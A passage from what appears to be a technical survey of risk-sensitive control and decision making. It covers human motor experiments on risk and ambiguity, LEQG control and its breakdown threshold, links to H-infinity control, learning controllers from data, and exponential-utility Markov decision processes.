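Researchers have fitted these formulas to people's movements in several experiments. In *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Feedback Control Accounts for Sensorimotor Behavior under Uncertainty* (Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert, 2010), six people steered a virtual ball towards the centre of a line while random forces pushed it sideways. They tried to minimise a penalty for missing the centre plus a penalty for steering. A risk-neutral controller would respond to a given ball position in the same way however strong the random forces were, while a risk-averse one, which corresponds to a negative β, would steer harder when the forces were stronger. Five of the six people steered harder under stronger forces when the steering penalty was low, and four did when it was high. The fitted coefficients were consistent across the two penalty levels for five people.

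The result doesn't distinguish aversion to risk from aversion to ambiguity. The subjects practised at each noise level, but the experiment never compared noise they knew with noise they didn't. According to the paper, its risk parameter could also be read as a robustness parameter.

The same team mostly found the opposite sign in a second experiment. Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert (2011), in *Risk-sensitivity and the mean-variance trade-off*, offered people a choice between a fixed effort, holding a handle against a spring at 10 cm, and a gamble between a smaller and a larger effort. Those who gambled got the smaller effort if they hit a target, whose size set the odds. Of the 14 people analysed, nine were risk-seeking, three were indistinguishable from risk-neutral and two were risk-averse. With utility measured as minus the distance in centimetres, the fitted β ranged from 0.92 for the most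 risk-seeking person to −0.4 for the most risk-averse. The fitted formula implies that, at a variance of 5 cm², the first would accept a gamble averaging up to 12.3 cm over the sure 10 cm, while the second would accept one averaging at most 9 cm. This experiment had no option with unknown odds either.

*Risk-Sensitivity in Bayesian Sensorimotor Integration* (Grau-Moya, Ortega and Braun, 2012) introduced a hidden quantity, the position of a target. Six people reached for a 4 mm wide target that was clearly visible, briefly shown as a blur, or invisible. They then pushed through a zone where the resistance depended on where they had crossed the target line. According to Grau Moya's thesis, when the left side was easier, people aimed on average 8.1 mm further left for invisible targets and 2.2 mm further left for blurred ones than they did without resistance. When the right side was easier,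 they aimed 8.0 and 3.2 mm further right. Their aim barely shifted for visible targets. Five of the six people showed this pattern.

The sign of β here is positive. Suppose a miss costs k times the squared distance from the target, the cost of resistance rises by a per unit of distance, and the target's position has variance σ². The best aiming point is then shifted towards the easy side by

a/(2k) + βaσ²,

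so a shift that grows with uncertainty implies optimism. A pessimist would become more careful about missing as uncertainty rose. The paper describes its subjects in similar terms, as people who "hope" that the target is on the easy side.

The paper concludes that a risk-neutral account can't explain the growing shift, but that conclusion depends on assuming that the penalty for an error is its squared distance from the target. The subjects heard one sound for a hit and another for a miss. If they cared only about hits, aiming 8 mm off centre would lower their chance of hitting an invisible target from about 16% to 12%, but would make them miss almost every visible one. A risk-neutral person would then also shift further towards the easy side when the target was invisible.

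Only the 2016 experiment by Grau-Moya and colleagues compared known with unknown odds. In each trial, participants chose between an urn with equal numbers of red and blue balls and one whose composition was partly or completely hidden. If they drew a blue ball, their next movement could meet unpleasant resistance. In the critical trials, they saw either equal numbers of red and blue balls from the hidden urn or none, so an expected-utility agent with a symmetric prior would be indifferent. When the second urn was completely hidden, 13 of the 16 participants chose the known urn significantly more than half the time. For 11 of the 16, this preference weakened as more balls became visible, as the tilt on the composition predicts.

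The same people also chose between a fully visible target and a partly or completely covered one. Of the 16, 13 preferred the completely covered target, and 11 switched from avoiding ambiguity with the urns to seeking it with the targets. In a second experiment, people saw pictures of the targets but a computer drew the outcome, and most still preferred the ambiguous option. The switch therefore came from how the display showed the uncertainty, and had little to do with whether the outcome depended on the person's skill.

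These choices separate ambiguity from risk in one respect, because each trial had only a good and a bad outcome, and the curvature of a utility function can't explain a preference between options with the same chance of success. But blue was always the bad colour in the urn task, so a belief that hidden urns contained more blue could also produce the aversion. Grau-Moya and colleagues fitted a model with such a skewed prior, as a version of Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory, but it fitted worse than the free-energy model (8165 against 8139, where lower is better).

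Only a version with the target pictures reversed the good and bad outcomes. In that version, most people preferred partly covered targets under both the original and the reversed rule, which no single belief can explain. With completely covered targets, they mostly switched to the known option when the rule was reversed. No single β can produce both this switch and the consistent preference for partly covered targets.

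The experiments therefore support the form of the model within a task better than they support treating β as a stable personal trait. *Distinct patterns of social contagion under risk and ambiguity* cites earlier evidence that people's attitudes to risk and ambiguity are separable in behaviour and brain activity. This is a reason to give a model of human choice separate coefficients for risk and ambiguity, but it doesn't determine their values.

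### Does the distinction matter for design?

The distinction is arguably only a relabelling. An agent that computes (1/β) log E_Q[exp(βU)] takes the same actions whether its designer calls β a preference for safety or a distrust of the model. The boundary between risk and ambiguity also depends on how the designer describes the problem. A draw from box A counts as risk, but someone who knew the positions of the balls could predict it. A program can represent the same 10% chance of a bad outcome as one number or as an average over two models.

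That last example also shows why the label can matter. Once the program contains both models, the designer has to choose which layer to tilt, and the running gamble is worth 4.49 or 8.94 depending on that choice. An agent that values the gamble at 4.49 will take a sure 8 instead, while one that values it at 8.94 will gamble. The choice also determines whether caution fades with evidence. A fixed tilt on the machine's unknown failure rate will make the agent wary of an unfamiliar machine but willing to rely on it after a thousand successful trials, whereas a fixed tilt on each outcome will leave the agent nearly as cautious about the remaining failures as it was at the start.

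An agent that tilts only the unknown parameter grows less cautious as data accumulate, because it comes to trust the best of its initial models even if all of them are wrong. If the machine fails only in conditions that the trials never included, and none of the models allows for this, the agent will have lost its caution before it meets those conditions. Protecting against this kind of error requires doubt about the models themselves, so some caution must remain after the agent has learned all it can within them.

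## What does risk sensitivity do to linear control, and when does it break down?

The gambles so far ended after one or two decisions, but a controller that steers a machine or sets an interest rate acts repeatedly, and each action changes the situation it faces next. Such problems rarely have an exact solution under exponential risk aversion. The main exception is a linear system with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, where a few lines of algebra give the best control. The same algebra shows that the method fails above a certain λ, where every action has infinite cost under the exponential criterion.

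### The linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem

The state x measures how far a system is from where it should be, for example the error in an antenna's direction. In each period the controller chooses u, noise w arrives, and the state becomes

x_next = Ax + Bu + w,

where w has mean 0 and variance Σ. The controller incurs a cost of ½(Mx² + Ru²) in each period, so both errors and effort are costly. A controller that minimises the expected total is solving the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem. It can find its best action by pretending that all future noise will be zero, planning a course and taking the first step. This is the certainty equivalence principle, and it means that the amount of noise has no effect on the control.

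Jacobson replaced the expected cost with its expected exponential in 1973, for a controller that observes the state exactly. Whittle's 1981 paper extended the theory to controllers that have only noisy measurements. With total cost C, the controller now minimises

(1/λ) log E[exp(λC)],

the negative of the certainty equivalent. The problem's name grows to linear-exponential-quadratic-Gaussian, or LEQG.

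### One step in full

Take a single period with cost

C = ½[Ru² + S(x + u + w)²],

where the controller knows x and chooses u before w arrives. Let y = x + u be the state it aims for. The average of exp(½λS(y + w)²) over the noise is an integral whose exponent is

½λS(y + w)² − w²/(2Σ).

For large w, the exponent behaves like ½(λS − 1/Σ)w². If λS < 1/Σ, the integrand decays in both tails and the average is finite. If λS > 1/Σ, the integrand grows without bound and the average is infinite. If the two are equal, the squared terms cancel, leaving a constant or an exponential in w, whose integral is also infinite. The risk-adjusted cost is therefore finite only if λSΣ < 1.

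Below that threshold, completing the square gives the risk-adjusted cost of the final state as

½S′y² − (1/(2λ)) log(1 − λSΣ), where 1/S′ = 1/S − λΣ.

The second term does not depend on u, so the controller acts as if there were no noise and the final error had weight S′ instead of S. Its best control is u = −S′x/(R + S′).

With R = S = Σ = 1, a risk-neutral controller applies the control −x/2. At λ = 0.5, S′ is 2 and the control is −2x/3. As λ approaches 1, S′ grows without limit and the control approaches −x, which targets zero exactly, regardless of the effort required. For λ ≥ 1, the expected exponential cost is infinite for every u. The next table shows the results for x = 3.

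| λ | S′ | Control | Average cost | Standard deviation of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | −1 | 3.00 | 2.12 |
| 0 | 1 | −1.5 | 2.75 | 1.66 |
| 0.5 | 2 | −2 | 3.00 | 1.22 |
| 0.9 | 10 | −2.73 | 4.26 | 0.76 |

A risk-averse controller acts more strongly than a risk-neutral one to keep the state near zero, because the same noise adds more to the squared error when the state is already far away. Vitale (2013), in *Pessimistic Optimal Choice for Risk-averse Agents*, found the same in two economic models. A risk-averse central bank moves interest rates more aggressively and gets less volatile inflation, and a risk-averse monopolist produces more than a risk-neutral one, accepting lower average profits for steadier ones. Vitale describes such agents as pessimistic but bold. This boldness depends on the noise being additive. If the effect of the control were uncertain, a stronger action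 would bring more noise, and a risk-averse controller might do less.

### Many steps

With several periods left, the future cost of a state x is ½S_t x² plus a constant, and the controller can compute S_t backwards from the end. Each step first adjusts for risk and then for the control:

1/S′ = 1/S_{t+1} − λΣ,

S_t = M + A²RS′/(R + B²S′),

and the control is u = −ABS′x/(R + B²S′). This is a Riccati recursion, the standard tool of linear control, and λ enters only through its first line. When the state has several components, the letters become matrices, and Stanford's slides give the condition for a finite cost as Σ⁻¹ − λS_{t+1} being positive definite at every step.

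The threshold depends on how long the task lasts. If every constant is 1 and the final state has the same weight as the others, the cost with one step left is finite for λ below 1, as before. The threshold falls to 0.586 with two steps and 0.519 with three, and approaches 0.5 over long horizons. An early disturbance persists and adds to the cost of later periods, so S_t is larger at the start of a long task than at its end. A designer who tests λ = 0.6 on one-step tasks will find a sensible controller, but a two-step task has no solution at the same λ.

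### Noise chosen by an opponent

The integral in the one-step problem has a useful property. When the exponent is quadratic in w and has a maximum, the integral equals the exponential of that maximum times a constant, and the constant does not depend on x or u. The controller can therefore replace the average over noise with a search for the worst noise. Whittle built a general method on this and stated it in *The risk-sensitive certainty equivalence principle* (1986). The controller plans as if an opponent chose w to maximise

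cost − w²/(2λΣ),

a quantity Whittle called the stress. The quadratic price keeps the opponent to plausible noise.

For x = 3 and λ = 0.5, the opponent chooses w = 1 and the controller chooses u = −2. Each choice is the best reply to the other. If the controller knew the noise would be 1, it would treat the state as 4 and offset half of it. If the opponent knew u = −2, it would lose more than it gained by raising w above 1.

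This opponent is simpler than the adversary in the variational formula, who chooses a whole distribution. For the same numbers, that adversary changes the noise from mean 0 and variance 1 to mean 1 and variance 2. Whittle's opponent chooses only the change in mean. The larger variance raises the cost by the same amount for every control, so it doesn't affect the decision.

When λ is negative, the second player helps the controller. *Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control* (Moehle, 2021) describes this as nature choosing noise that trades off optimism against plausibility. At λ = −1 and x = 3, the controller expects helpful noise of −1 and applies an input of only −1.

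Moehle also uses the principle as a heuristic in settings where it is not exact. Model predictive control, a common industrial method, replaces unknown quantities with forecasts, plans ahead, takes one step and plans again. Moehle's version replaces them with the worst plausible noise instead, so it can handle limits on the state and control, convex costs that are not quadratic, and noise that is not Gaussian. Finding the worst noise exactly is computationally hard for a risk-averse controller, and the method uses an approximate search. For a risk-seeking controller, the corresponding problem is convex and easy to solve.

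### What the controller believes about the state

Suppose now that the controller has only an estimate μ of the current state, with variance V. Ordinary LQG control separates estimation from control. A Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking a linear system from noisy measurements, produces the estimate without using the cost function, and the controller then acts as if the estimate were the true state.

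Under risk aversion the opponent also chooses the current state, at a price of (x − μ)²/(2λV). If the future cost of state x is ½Sx², the worst plausible state is

μ/(1 − λVS).

In the one-step problem at λ = 0.5, S for the current state is 2/3. With μ = 3 and V = 0.5, the controller acts as if the state were 3.6 and chooses −2.4, compared with −2 when the state is known to be 3. The threshold also falls from 1 to 2/3 because the final state now has a variance of 1.5, so better measurements allow more risk aversion.

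Risk sensitivity also changes the state estimate, because the costs already incurred are uncertain too. *Formulas for Discrete Time LQR, LQG, LEQG and Minimax LQG Optimal Control* (Shaiju and Petersen, 2008) gives the filter, which replaces the estimate's variance V with V′ before each update, where 1/V′ = 1/V − λM. With M = 1 and λ = 0.5, an estimate of 3 with variance 0.5 enters the next update as 4 with variance 0.67. The filter treats past states as worse than the data suggest, and the larger variance gives new measurements more weight.

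The controller's working beliefs now depend on its cost function. Two risk-averse controllers with identical sensors and models will form different estimates if one penalizes errors more heavily, so the estimates are unsuitable for anyone who wants a reading of the state that isn't skewed by costs. The calculation is also longer. *iRiSC* (2021), which extends the method to nonlinear systems with imperfect observations, notes that the controller now needs a forward pass over the past as well as a backward recursion, and must then combine the two.

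### Neurotic breakdown and euphoria

Whittle called the failure at high λ "neurotic breakdown". He meant that the controller is so pessimistic that the extra weight it gives bad outcomes is no longer offset by their rarity. Every action is then infinitely bad, so the controller has no basis for choosing among them.

The breakdown occurs when the penalty on the adversary no longer outweighs the cost it can add. Moving the mean of the noise from 0 to m requires m²/(2Σ) nats, for which the adversary incurs a penalty of m²/(2λΣ). The move adds roughly ½Sm² to the controller's cost. Both terms grow as m², so their coefficients determine which is larger, and once λSΣ reaches 1 nothing limits the adversary. The earlier example of exponentially distributed losses broke down for the same reason, although its cost and penalty both grew linearly.

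Whether the objective breaks down thus depends on how fast the cost grows for large errors, as well as on λ. Under Gaussian noise, a cost that grew only linearly with the error would never cause a breakdown, while one that grew as the fourth power would cause one at every positive λ. *On the Convergence of the Iterative Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Algorithm* (2019) notes that the objective is defined for every degree of risk aversion if the dynamics are bounded.

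Real disturbances are bounded, so a designer could cut off the tails of the noise distribution. This makes the risk-adjusted cost finite, but above the threshold its value depends almost entirely on where the cutoff is, and no data can determine that. In the one-step example at λ = 1.5 with y = 0, the risk-adjusted cost of the final state is about 15 if the noise can't exceed 10 in size and about 65 if it can't exceed 20, even though noise beyond 10 standard deviations essentially never happens under the Gaussian model.

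The breakdown threshold also depends on the order of events, so a published condition applies only to the order for which it was derived. If the controller in the one-step problem could see w before choosing u, it would offset half of x + w. The remaining cost would be ¼(x + w)², and breakdown would occur at λ = 2 instead of 1.

Software can miss this breakdown. The opponent calculation, which finds the worst noise and then the best reply to it, gives the control −x/(2 − λ). This is correct below λ = 1, but the calculation also gives a finite control between 1 and 2, where every control has infinite cost. At λ = 1.5, both this calculation and the ordinary formula give −2x, which looks like ordinary overcorrection. The only warning is that S′ in the ordinary formula is negative, at −2. In Moehle's terms, planning with foresight gives only a lower bound on the true cost, and that bound can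 be finite when the true cost is infinite. A program therefore has to check separately that λSΣ < 1.

In euphoric breakdown, the optimistic counterpart, the agent is so confident of good luck that it assigns its problem an infinitely good value. This can't happen in the examples so far, because their costs are never negative and so can't fall below zero. If the final squared term were a reward instead of a cost, an optimist with λ = −1 or below would assign every control an infinitely good value. Both breakdowns require a payoff that is unbounded in the direction the agent exaggerates.

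### The link to H-infinity control

H-infinity control, which George Zames introduced in 1981, uses no probabilities. The disturbance can be any signal, and the designer asks for a guarantee that starting from x = 0,

total of (Mx² + Ru²) ≤ g² × total of w².

The bound g limits how much the system amplifies disturbances, so a smaller g gives a stronger guarantee. One way to find a controller that meets the bound is to solve a game in which an opponent chooses w to maximise half the left side minus half the right side.

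With Σ = 1, this is Whittle's game. The opponent pays ½g²w² in one and w²/(2λ) in the other, so they match when

g² = 1/λ.

The quantity g² is the penalty weight θ used earlier. (For a different noise variance Σ, g² = 1/(λΣ).) As λ rises, the controller must guarantee a smaller g, and breakdown occurs at the smallest g that any controller can guarantee.

For example, in the long-running problem with every constant equal to 1, the controller uses u = −Kx, and the most damaging disturbance is a steady push in one direction. For that push, the ratio of cost to disturbance energy is (1 + K²)/K².

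| λ | K | Average cost per period | Worst ratio | Guaranteed bound 1/λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.618 | 0.81 | 3.62 | none |
| 0.3 | 0.796 | 0.85 | 2.58 | 3.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.884 | 0.90 | 2.28 | 2.50 |
| Approaching 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

No controller can guarantee a ratio below 2, so λ can't go above 0.5. Below the breakdown point, the controller does better than its guarantee. The worst disturbance is persistent in economic models too. In QuantEcon's *Robust Consumption Smoothing and Precautionary Savings*, the consumer's worst-case model makes income shocks more persistent than they are in the baseline, and the consumer's problem also has a breakdown point.

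If an H_∞-norm bound is not too strict, many controllers meet it. Glover and Doyle (1988), in *Relations between H_∞ and risk sensitive controllers*, identified the risk-sensitive controller as the one among them that maximises an entropy integral. *State-space formulae for all stabilizing controllers that satisfy an H_∞-norm bound* (1988) describes the whole set using two Riccati equations.

The integral comes from looking at the system one frequency at a time. Let |G(ω)|² be the ratio of cost to disturbance energy for a disturbance that oscillates at frequency ω. A formula that Won, in *Cost Distribution Shaping*, attributes to Glover and Doyle gives the long-run risk-adjusted cost per period. In the present notation and for a single noise source, it is

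−(1/(4πλ)) ∫ log(1 − λ|G(ω)|²) dω,

with ω running from −π to π. It holds when |G(ω)|² stays below 1/λ at every frequency, which is the H-infinity bound. For small λ the formula reduces to half the average of |G|², the ordinary LQG cost. As |G|² approaches 1/λ at some frequency, the logarithm there falls steeply. An H-infinity bound constrains only the highest peak, whereas the risk-sensitive controller cares about every frequency and most about those near the limit.

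Glover and Doyle define entropy as the integral without a minus sign in front, so the best controller has the maximum entropy. Later papers such as *Solutions to the H-infinity General Distance Problem Which Minimize an Entropy Integral* (1990) reverse the sign and minimize the entropy, which gives the same controller.

The guarantee extends to errors in the model, because a wrong equation of motion acts like a disturbance that depends on the state. Dupuis, James and Petersen (2000), in *Robust Properties of Risk–Sensitive Control*, proved this for continuous-time systems. If the squared error in the drift is at most c times the squared state plus a constant, and g²c is below 1, the real system remains stable. Because the proof uses relative entropy, it covers only errors in the drift, which is the limit already noted for continuous time. The paper also shows that a designer concerned about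 the noise can start from a broader kind of reference process than a diffusion. The problem is milder in discrete time, where the adversary in the one-step example doubled the variance with finite relative entropy.

### Control with a limited amount of model error

Unlike the parameter λ, a budget specifies how much model error the controller can withstand. In the one-step problem, using a budget also removes the breakdown, because the λ that matches a given budget rises as the budget grows but never reaches 1.

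With a fixed budget, however, the controller becomes almost risk-neutral when the state is large. With x = 3 and a budget of 0.65 nats, the best control is −2, the same as at λ = 0.5. With x = 30 and the same budget, it is −15.6, close to the risk-neutral −15, while a controller with λ = 0.5 would choose −20. This happens because the budget lets the adversary shift the noise by only about one standard deviation, which hardly matters when the state is 30. That is appropriate if the model's errors don't depend on the state, but an error in A does more harm the larger x is.

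In 2000, Ian Petersen, Matthew James and Paul Dupuis solved a version that allows for this, known as minimax LQG control. The designer chooses a signal z, a combination of the state and control that is larger where the model is more doubtful, and limits the relative entropy to half the sum of a constant d and the expected total of z². The limit on the adversary then rises when the system moves into regions where the model is poor.

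Shaiju and Petersen give the discrete-time solution. For a trial value of the multiplier τ, the designer adds τz²/2 to the cost of each period, solves the LEQG problem with λ = 1/τ, and adds τd/2 to the result. Any τ that gives a finite total guarantees a limit on the controller's expected cost for every permitted model error. The τ with the lowest total gives the minimax controller. If no τ gives a finite total, no controller can guarantee a finite cost, so control breaks down again when the permitted error grows too fast with the state.

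Fochesato, Falconi and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust LQG with Kullback-Leibler Ambiguity Sets*, let an adversary choose each period's noise distribution from a separate KL ball. They prove that the best controller is still linear and the worst noise still Gaussian, even when the adversary may choose non-Gaussian noise. *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) treats KL balls as one case of a wider class. Fochesato and colleagues criticise methods that fix a penalty on KL divergence instead of a limit, because the resulting worst case may lie outside the set of models the designer had in mind.

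Their basic version is limited to noise that has mean zero and is independent from one period to the next, so the adversary can change how large the noise is but can't push steadily in one direction. In a linear-quadratic problem, the amount of noise does not affect the feedback rule, so the controller responds to its estimated state exactly as an ordinary one would and is robust only in how it weighs its measurements. They treat errors in the system's equations separately, using a budget that depends on the controller's decisions and solving the problem approximately.

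### Performance in ordinary conditions

Lim and Zhou (2001), in *Risk-Sensitive Control with HARA Utility*, object that exponential and H-infinity controllers may perform poorly in normal conditions because they are optimised for the worst ones. The objection must be partly right, since only the risk-neutral controller minimises the average cost when the model is correct. Its importance depends on how much higher the other controllers' average cost is. The next table gives the average cost per period of three controllers designed for A = 1 when the true A is different.

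| True A | λ = 0 | λ = 0.3 | λ approaching 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 1.3 | 1.29 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 | Grows without limit | 4.48 | 1.96 |

With a correct model, λ = 0.3 raises the average cost by 5% and the most cautious controller raises it by 24%. Both do better than the risk-neutral controller if disturbances die away more slowly than the model predicts. If disturbances die away faster, the cautious controllers compare even less favorably, because they use extra control effort to correct errors that would have disappeared anyway. For a designer who doesn't know which way the model is wrong, caution protects against instability but worsens performance when the model's error is harmless.

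Stanford's worked example shows a similar pattern. As λ rises from 0 to 1.25, the average cost increases by about 5% and its standard deviation falls by 8%. Raising λ further to 2 adds another 15% to the average but takes only 2% more off the standard deviation. The tail still improves, since the risk-sensitive cost evaluated at λ = 2 falls from 0.79 to 0.74. Moehle reports a better trade-off for a battery that supplies an uncertain load, where the cautious policy reduced the risk of a very bad outcome with a negligible effect on average performance. These examples suggest that moderate risk aversion often worsens average performance only slightly, and that most of the loss occurs close to breakdown.

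Lim and Zhou propose replacing the exponential of the cost with a power of it, which gives extreme costs less weight. In the corresponding game, the opponent is less aggressive. They argue that such controllers should do better in normal conditions while remaining robust, but acknowledge that this has yet to be conclusively verified. Their general results also assume bounded costs, so they don't cover the quadratic costs that cause breakdown.

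### Learning the controller from data

All of this assumes that the controller knows A, B and Σ. Near breakdown, small errors in their values matter a great deal. In the one-step problem with λ = 0.9, the cost is finite if the noise variance is 1 and infinite if the variance is 1.12.

*Regret Bounds for Episodic Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) gives the first regret bounds for a controller that learns over repeated episodes in this setting. Regret is the total extra cost compared with a controller that knew the system from the start. It grows as the logarithm of the number of episodes if the data satisfy an identifiability condition, and as the square root of that number otherwise.

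A learner usually has to explore by trying actions it would not otherwise take. Lleo and Runggaldier (2025), in *Exploratory Randomization for Discrete-Time Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian (LEQG) Problem*, add Gaussian noise to the control for this exploration. The variational formula turns the problem into a risk-neutral game in which an opponent can shift the means of both the system's noise and the exploration noise, with an entropy penalty on each shift. The entropy term here follows from the risk aversion, whereas other work on exploration adds one to the objective by hand.

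The opponent can also exploit the agent's exploration noise, so exploring lowers the breakdown point. In the one-step problem, exploration noise with a variance of 0.25 lowers it from 1 to about 0.76, so a very cautious agent can't explore much. Lleo and Runggaldier allow the exploration variance to shrink over time, which fits the usual view that exploration is most valuable early on. Their paper derives the optimal control and its value, but it doesn't give a learning algorithm and only sketches how the agent would update its estimates of unknown parameters.

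Another approach skips the model and adjusts the feedback rule K directly, following the slope of the cost as reinforcement learning does. This can get stuck at a rule that no small change improves but that is far from the best. *Policy Optimization of Mixed H2/H-infinity Control* (Pai, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) shows that this cannot happen for a controller that minimises an upper bound on its average cost while meeting an H-infinity bound. When the same costs define both the average and the H-infinity bound, this controller is Glover and Doyle's maximum-entropy controller.

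Pai and colleagues prove that every rule where the slope is zero is the best rule overall, even though the set of permitted rules is generally not convex. In the case that matches risk-sensitive control, exactly one such rule exists. If the average and the bound use different costs, there may be none, but one always exists when the bound is loose enough. The set of permitted rules is also connected, so any permitted rule can be changed continuously into any other without violating the bound. *Zeroth-Order Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization with Convex Liftings and Its Application to State-Feedback H∞ Policy Optimization* (2026) presents a method for pure H-infinity control, where the cost has kinks. The method uses only measured costs, not slopes.

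These guarantees apply to linear systems. For nonlinear ones, engineers usually approximate the system as linear and the cost as quadratic around a planned path, solve the resulting LEQG problem, update the path and repeat. Each round has its own breakdown point, so the problem may have a solution for a given λ around one path but not around the next.

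## How does an exponential-utility agent plan over many steps?

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes planning problems with a finite set of states, rather than the continuous states of linear control. At each step the agent observes a state s, chooses an action a and receives a reward r(s, a), and the next state is s′ with probability P(s′|s, a). A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is stationary if it depends only on the current state, not on the time. With exponential utility, whether the best policy is stationary depends on how the agent combines risk with discounting.

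### Multiplying instead of adding

Howard and Matheson solved the undiscounted problem in their 1972 paper, *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the agent can deal with one reward at a time. Let W_t(s) be the lowest expected value of exp(−λ × remaining reward) that the agent can reach from state s at step t. Then

W_t(s) = min over a of exp(−λr(s, a)) Σ P(s′|s, a) W_{t+1}(s′),

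with W equal to 1 after the last step. Writing V for the certainty equivalent −(1/λ) log W gives

V_t(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) − (1/λ) log Σ P(s′|s, a) exp(−λV_{t+1}(s′)) }.

This is the ordinary Bellman equation of dynamic programming with a certainty equivalent in place of the average. Past rewards drop out of the equation because wealth has no effect on a CARA agent's choices. With most other utility functions, the agent would have to remember its total reward so far.

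For a process that never ends, Howard and Matheson maximise the certainty equivalent per step. The course notes *Risk Sensitive MDPs* multiply each transition probability by the reward factor. Under a fixed policy, each step then multiplies W by the same matrix, and in the long run W changes at each step by a constant factor equal to the matrix's largest eigenvalue.

Suppose a machine earns 10 per step when it works and 0 when it is broken, and λ = 0.1. If it is broken 10% of the time, independently at each step, it is worth 8.41 per step, the same as the running gamble. Now suppose instead a working machine breaks with probability 2% per step and a broken one recovers with probability 18%. The machine is still broken 10% of the time, but its value falls to 1.95 per step because long outages make the total much more variable.

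A temporary state can even determine the long-run value. If the machine never breaks again after its first repair, its long-run average is 10 per step whether it starts out working or broken. Its risk-averse value is 10 per step if it starts out working, but 1.98 if it starts out broken. The chance of a very long first outage shrinks exponentially with its length, but the penalty under exponential utility grows exponentially. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, note that this dependence on the starting state differs from the risk-neutral theory.

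### What discounting changes

With a discount factor γ below 1, a reward at step t counts for γ^t as much as a reward now. The exponential of the discounted total splits into

exp(−λr₀) × exp(−λγ(r₁ + γr₂ + …)).

The second factor is the same problem one step later, with risk aversion λγ instead of λ. By step t, the effective coefficient has fallen to λγ^t. The recursion therefore has to keep track of it:

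V(s; λ) = max over a of { r(s, a) − (1/λ) log Σ P(s′|s, a) exp(−λγV(s′; λγ)) }.

To find the value at one λ, the agent needs the values at λγ, λγ² and so on.

Suppose the agent can choose between the running gamble and a sure 8 at every step, with λ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. It prefers the gamble once its coefficient is below about 0.151, so it plans to take the sure 8 twelve times and the gamble at every step after that. It plans to switch because the prize by then, discounted to the start, is worth less than 3, and a CARA agent is almost risk-neutral about small stakes.

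Jaquette's *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes* (1976) showed that optimal policies need not be stationary, but that in a finite MDP some optimal policy becomes stationary after a finite time. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe, Naskar and colleagues, 2026) points out that this time depends on quantities the agent usually doesn't know. Existing algorithms pick a step, assume risk neutrality from then on and work backwards, which ignores any remaining risk aversion.

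The agent follows this plan only if it stores its reduced coefficient. If it plans again at step 12 with the coefficient reset to 0.5, it takes the sure 8 and postpones the gamble again. If it resets the coefficient every time it replans, it never gambles. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz explain that including the accumulated discount in the state removes this inconsistency, because the agent then carries its reduced coefficient forward.

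### Applying the certainty equivalent at every step

The alternative is to keep λ fixed and apply the certainty equivalent afresh at each step:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) − (γ/λ) log Σ P(s′|s, a) exp(−λV(s′)) }.

Researchers call this criterion nested or recursive. Evan Porteus studied a recursion of this kind in 1975, and Hansen and Sargent's *Discounted Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Control* (1995) applied the approach to linear systems. Each application of the right-hand side shrinks any error in V by at least a factor of γ, so the equation has one solution and simple iteration converges to it. Mortensen and Talebi's *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) lists as an advantage over the total criterion that a stationary optimal policy exists.

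The two criteria agree when γ = 1 but can disagree after two steps when γ < 1. Suppose γ = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, and the agent chooses now between the running gamble and the sure 8, with the payoff arriving at the next step.

| Criterion | Gamble | Sure 8 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | −5 log(0.1 + 0.9e^(−1)) = 4.21 | 4 | Gamble |
| Nested | 0.5 × [−5 log(0.1 + 0.9e^(−2))] = 3.76 | 4 | Sure 8 |

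The total criterion first discounts the 10 to 5 and then adjusts for risk. The nested criterion adjusts for risk at full size and discounts the result. (Porteus put the discount inside the exponential, which is the same recursion with λγ in place of λ. His version therefore matches the total criterion in this example and can differ only with a further random step.)

The nested and total criteria can lead to very different behavior over long horizons. Thoppe and colleagues describe an agent that can stay safe for a reward of 0 or take a risk for a reward of 1, with a 1% chance of falling into a state that gives a reward of −10 per step forever. With γ = 0.9, a risk-neutral agent takes the risk. Under the nested criterion with a coefficient of 0.1, the risky action is worth −47.6 and the agent always stays safe. Under the total criterion with the same initial coefficient, the agent stays safe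 for roughly 40 steps and then takes the risk at every step, so it is certain to fall into the bad state eventually. This is optimal under the total criterion, because a disaster that far ahead hardly affects the discounted total. A designer who wants lasting caution would have to use the nested criterion or discount less.

However, the nested value does not measure the risk of the total. In another example from Thoppe and colleagues, the agent repeatedly chooses between two options at λ = 1. The first gives an even chance of 4 at the next step. The second gives 0.5 immediately and a one-in-four chance of 4 at the next step. The second option is better under the nested criterion at every discount factor γ, but always taking the first is better under the total criterion when γ is close enough to 1, and the gap in value grows without limit as γ approaches 1. This is because the first option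 has the higher average and, under the total criterion, the agent is close to risk-neutral for most of a long future.

Thoppe and colleagues prove that for any stationary policy, Porteus's value is at most the certainty equivalent of the total, so the nested solution maximises a lower bound on that certainty equivalent. The choice of criterion matters most for agents that run indefinitely. For tasks that are sure to end and have no negative rewards, Thoppe and colleagues prove that the best values under the two criteria differ by at most a constant times 1 − γ.

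### What the adversary pays at each step

The variational formula turns the nested recursion into a game:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ min over P′ of [ E_P′[V(s′)] + θ KL(P′‖P(·|s, a)) ] }.

After each action, an adversary may replace the transition probabilities, with a penalty of θ = 1/λ per nat of KL divergence from the original ones. Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures*, connect recursive criteria in general to robust MDPs, in which the agent plans against a set of possible transition laws. Here the KL penalty limits the adversary instead of a hard boundary on that set.

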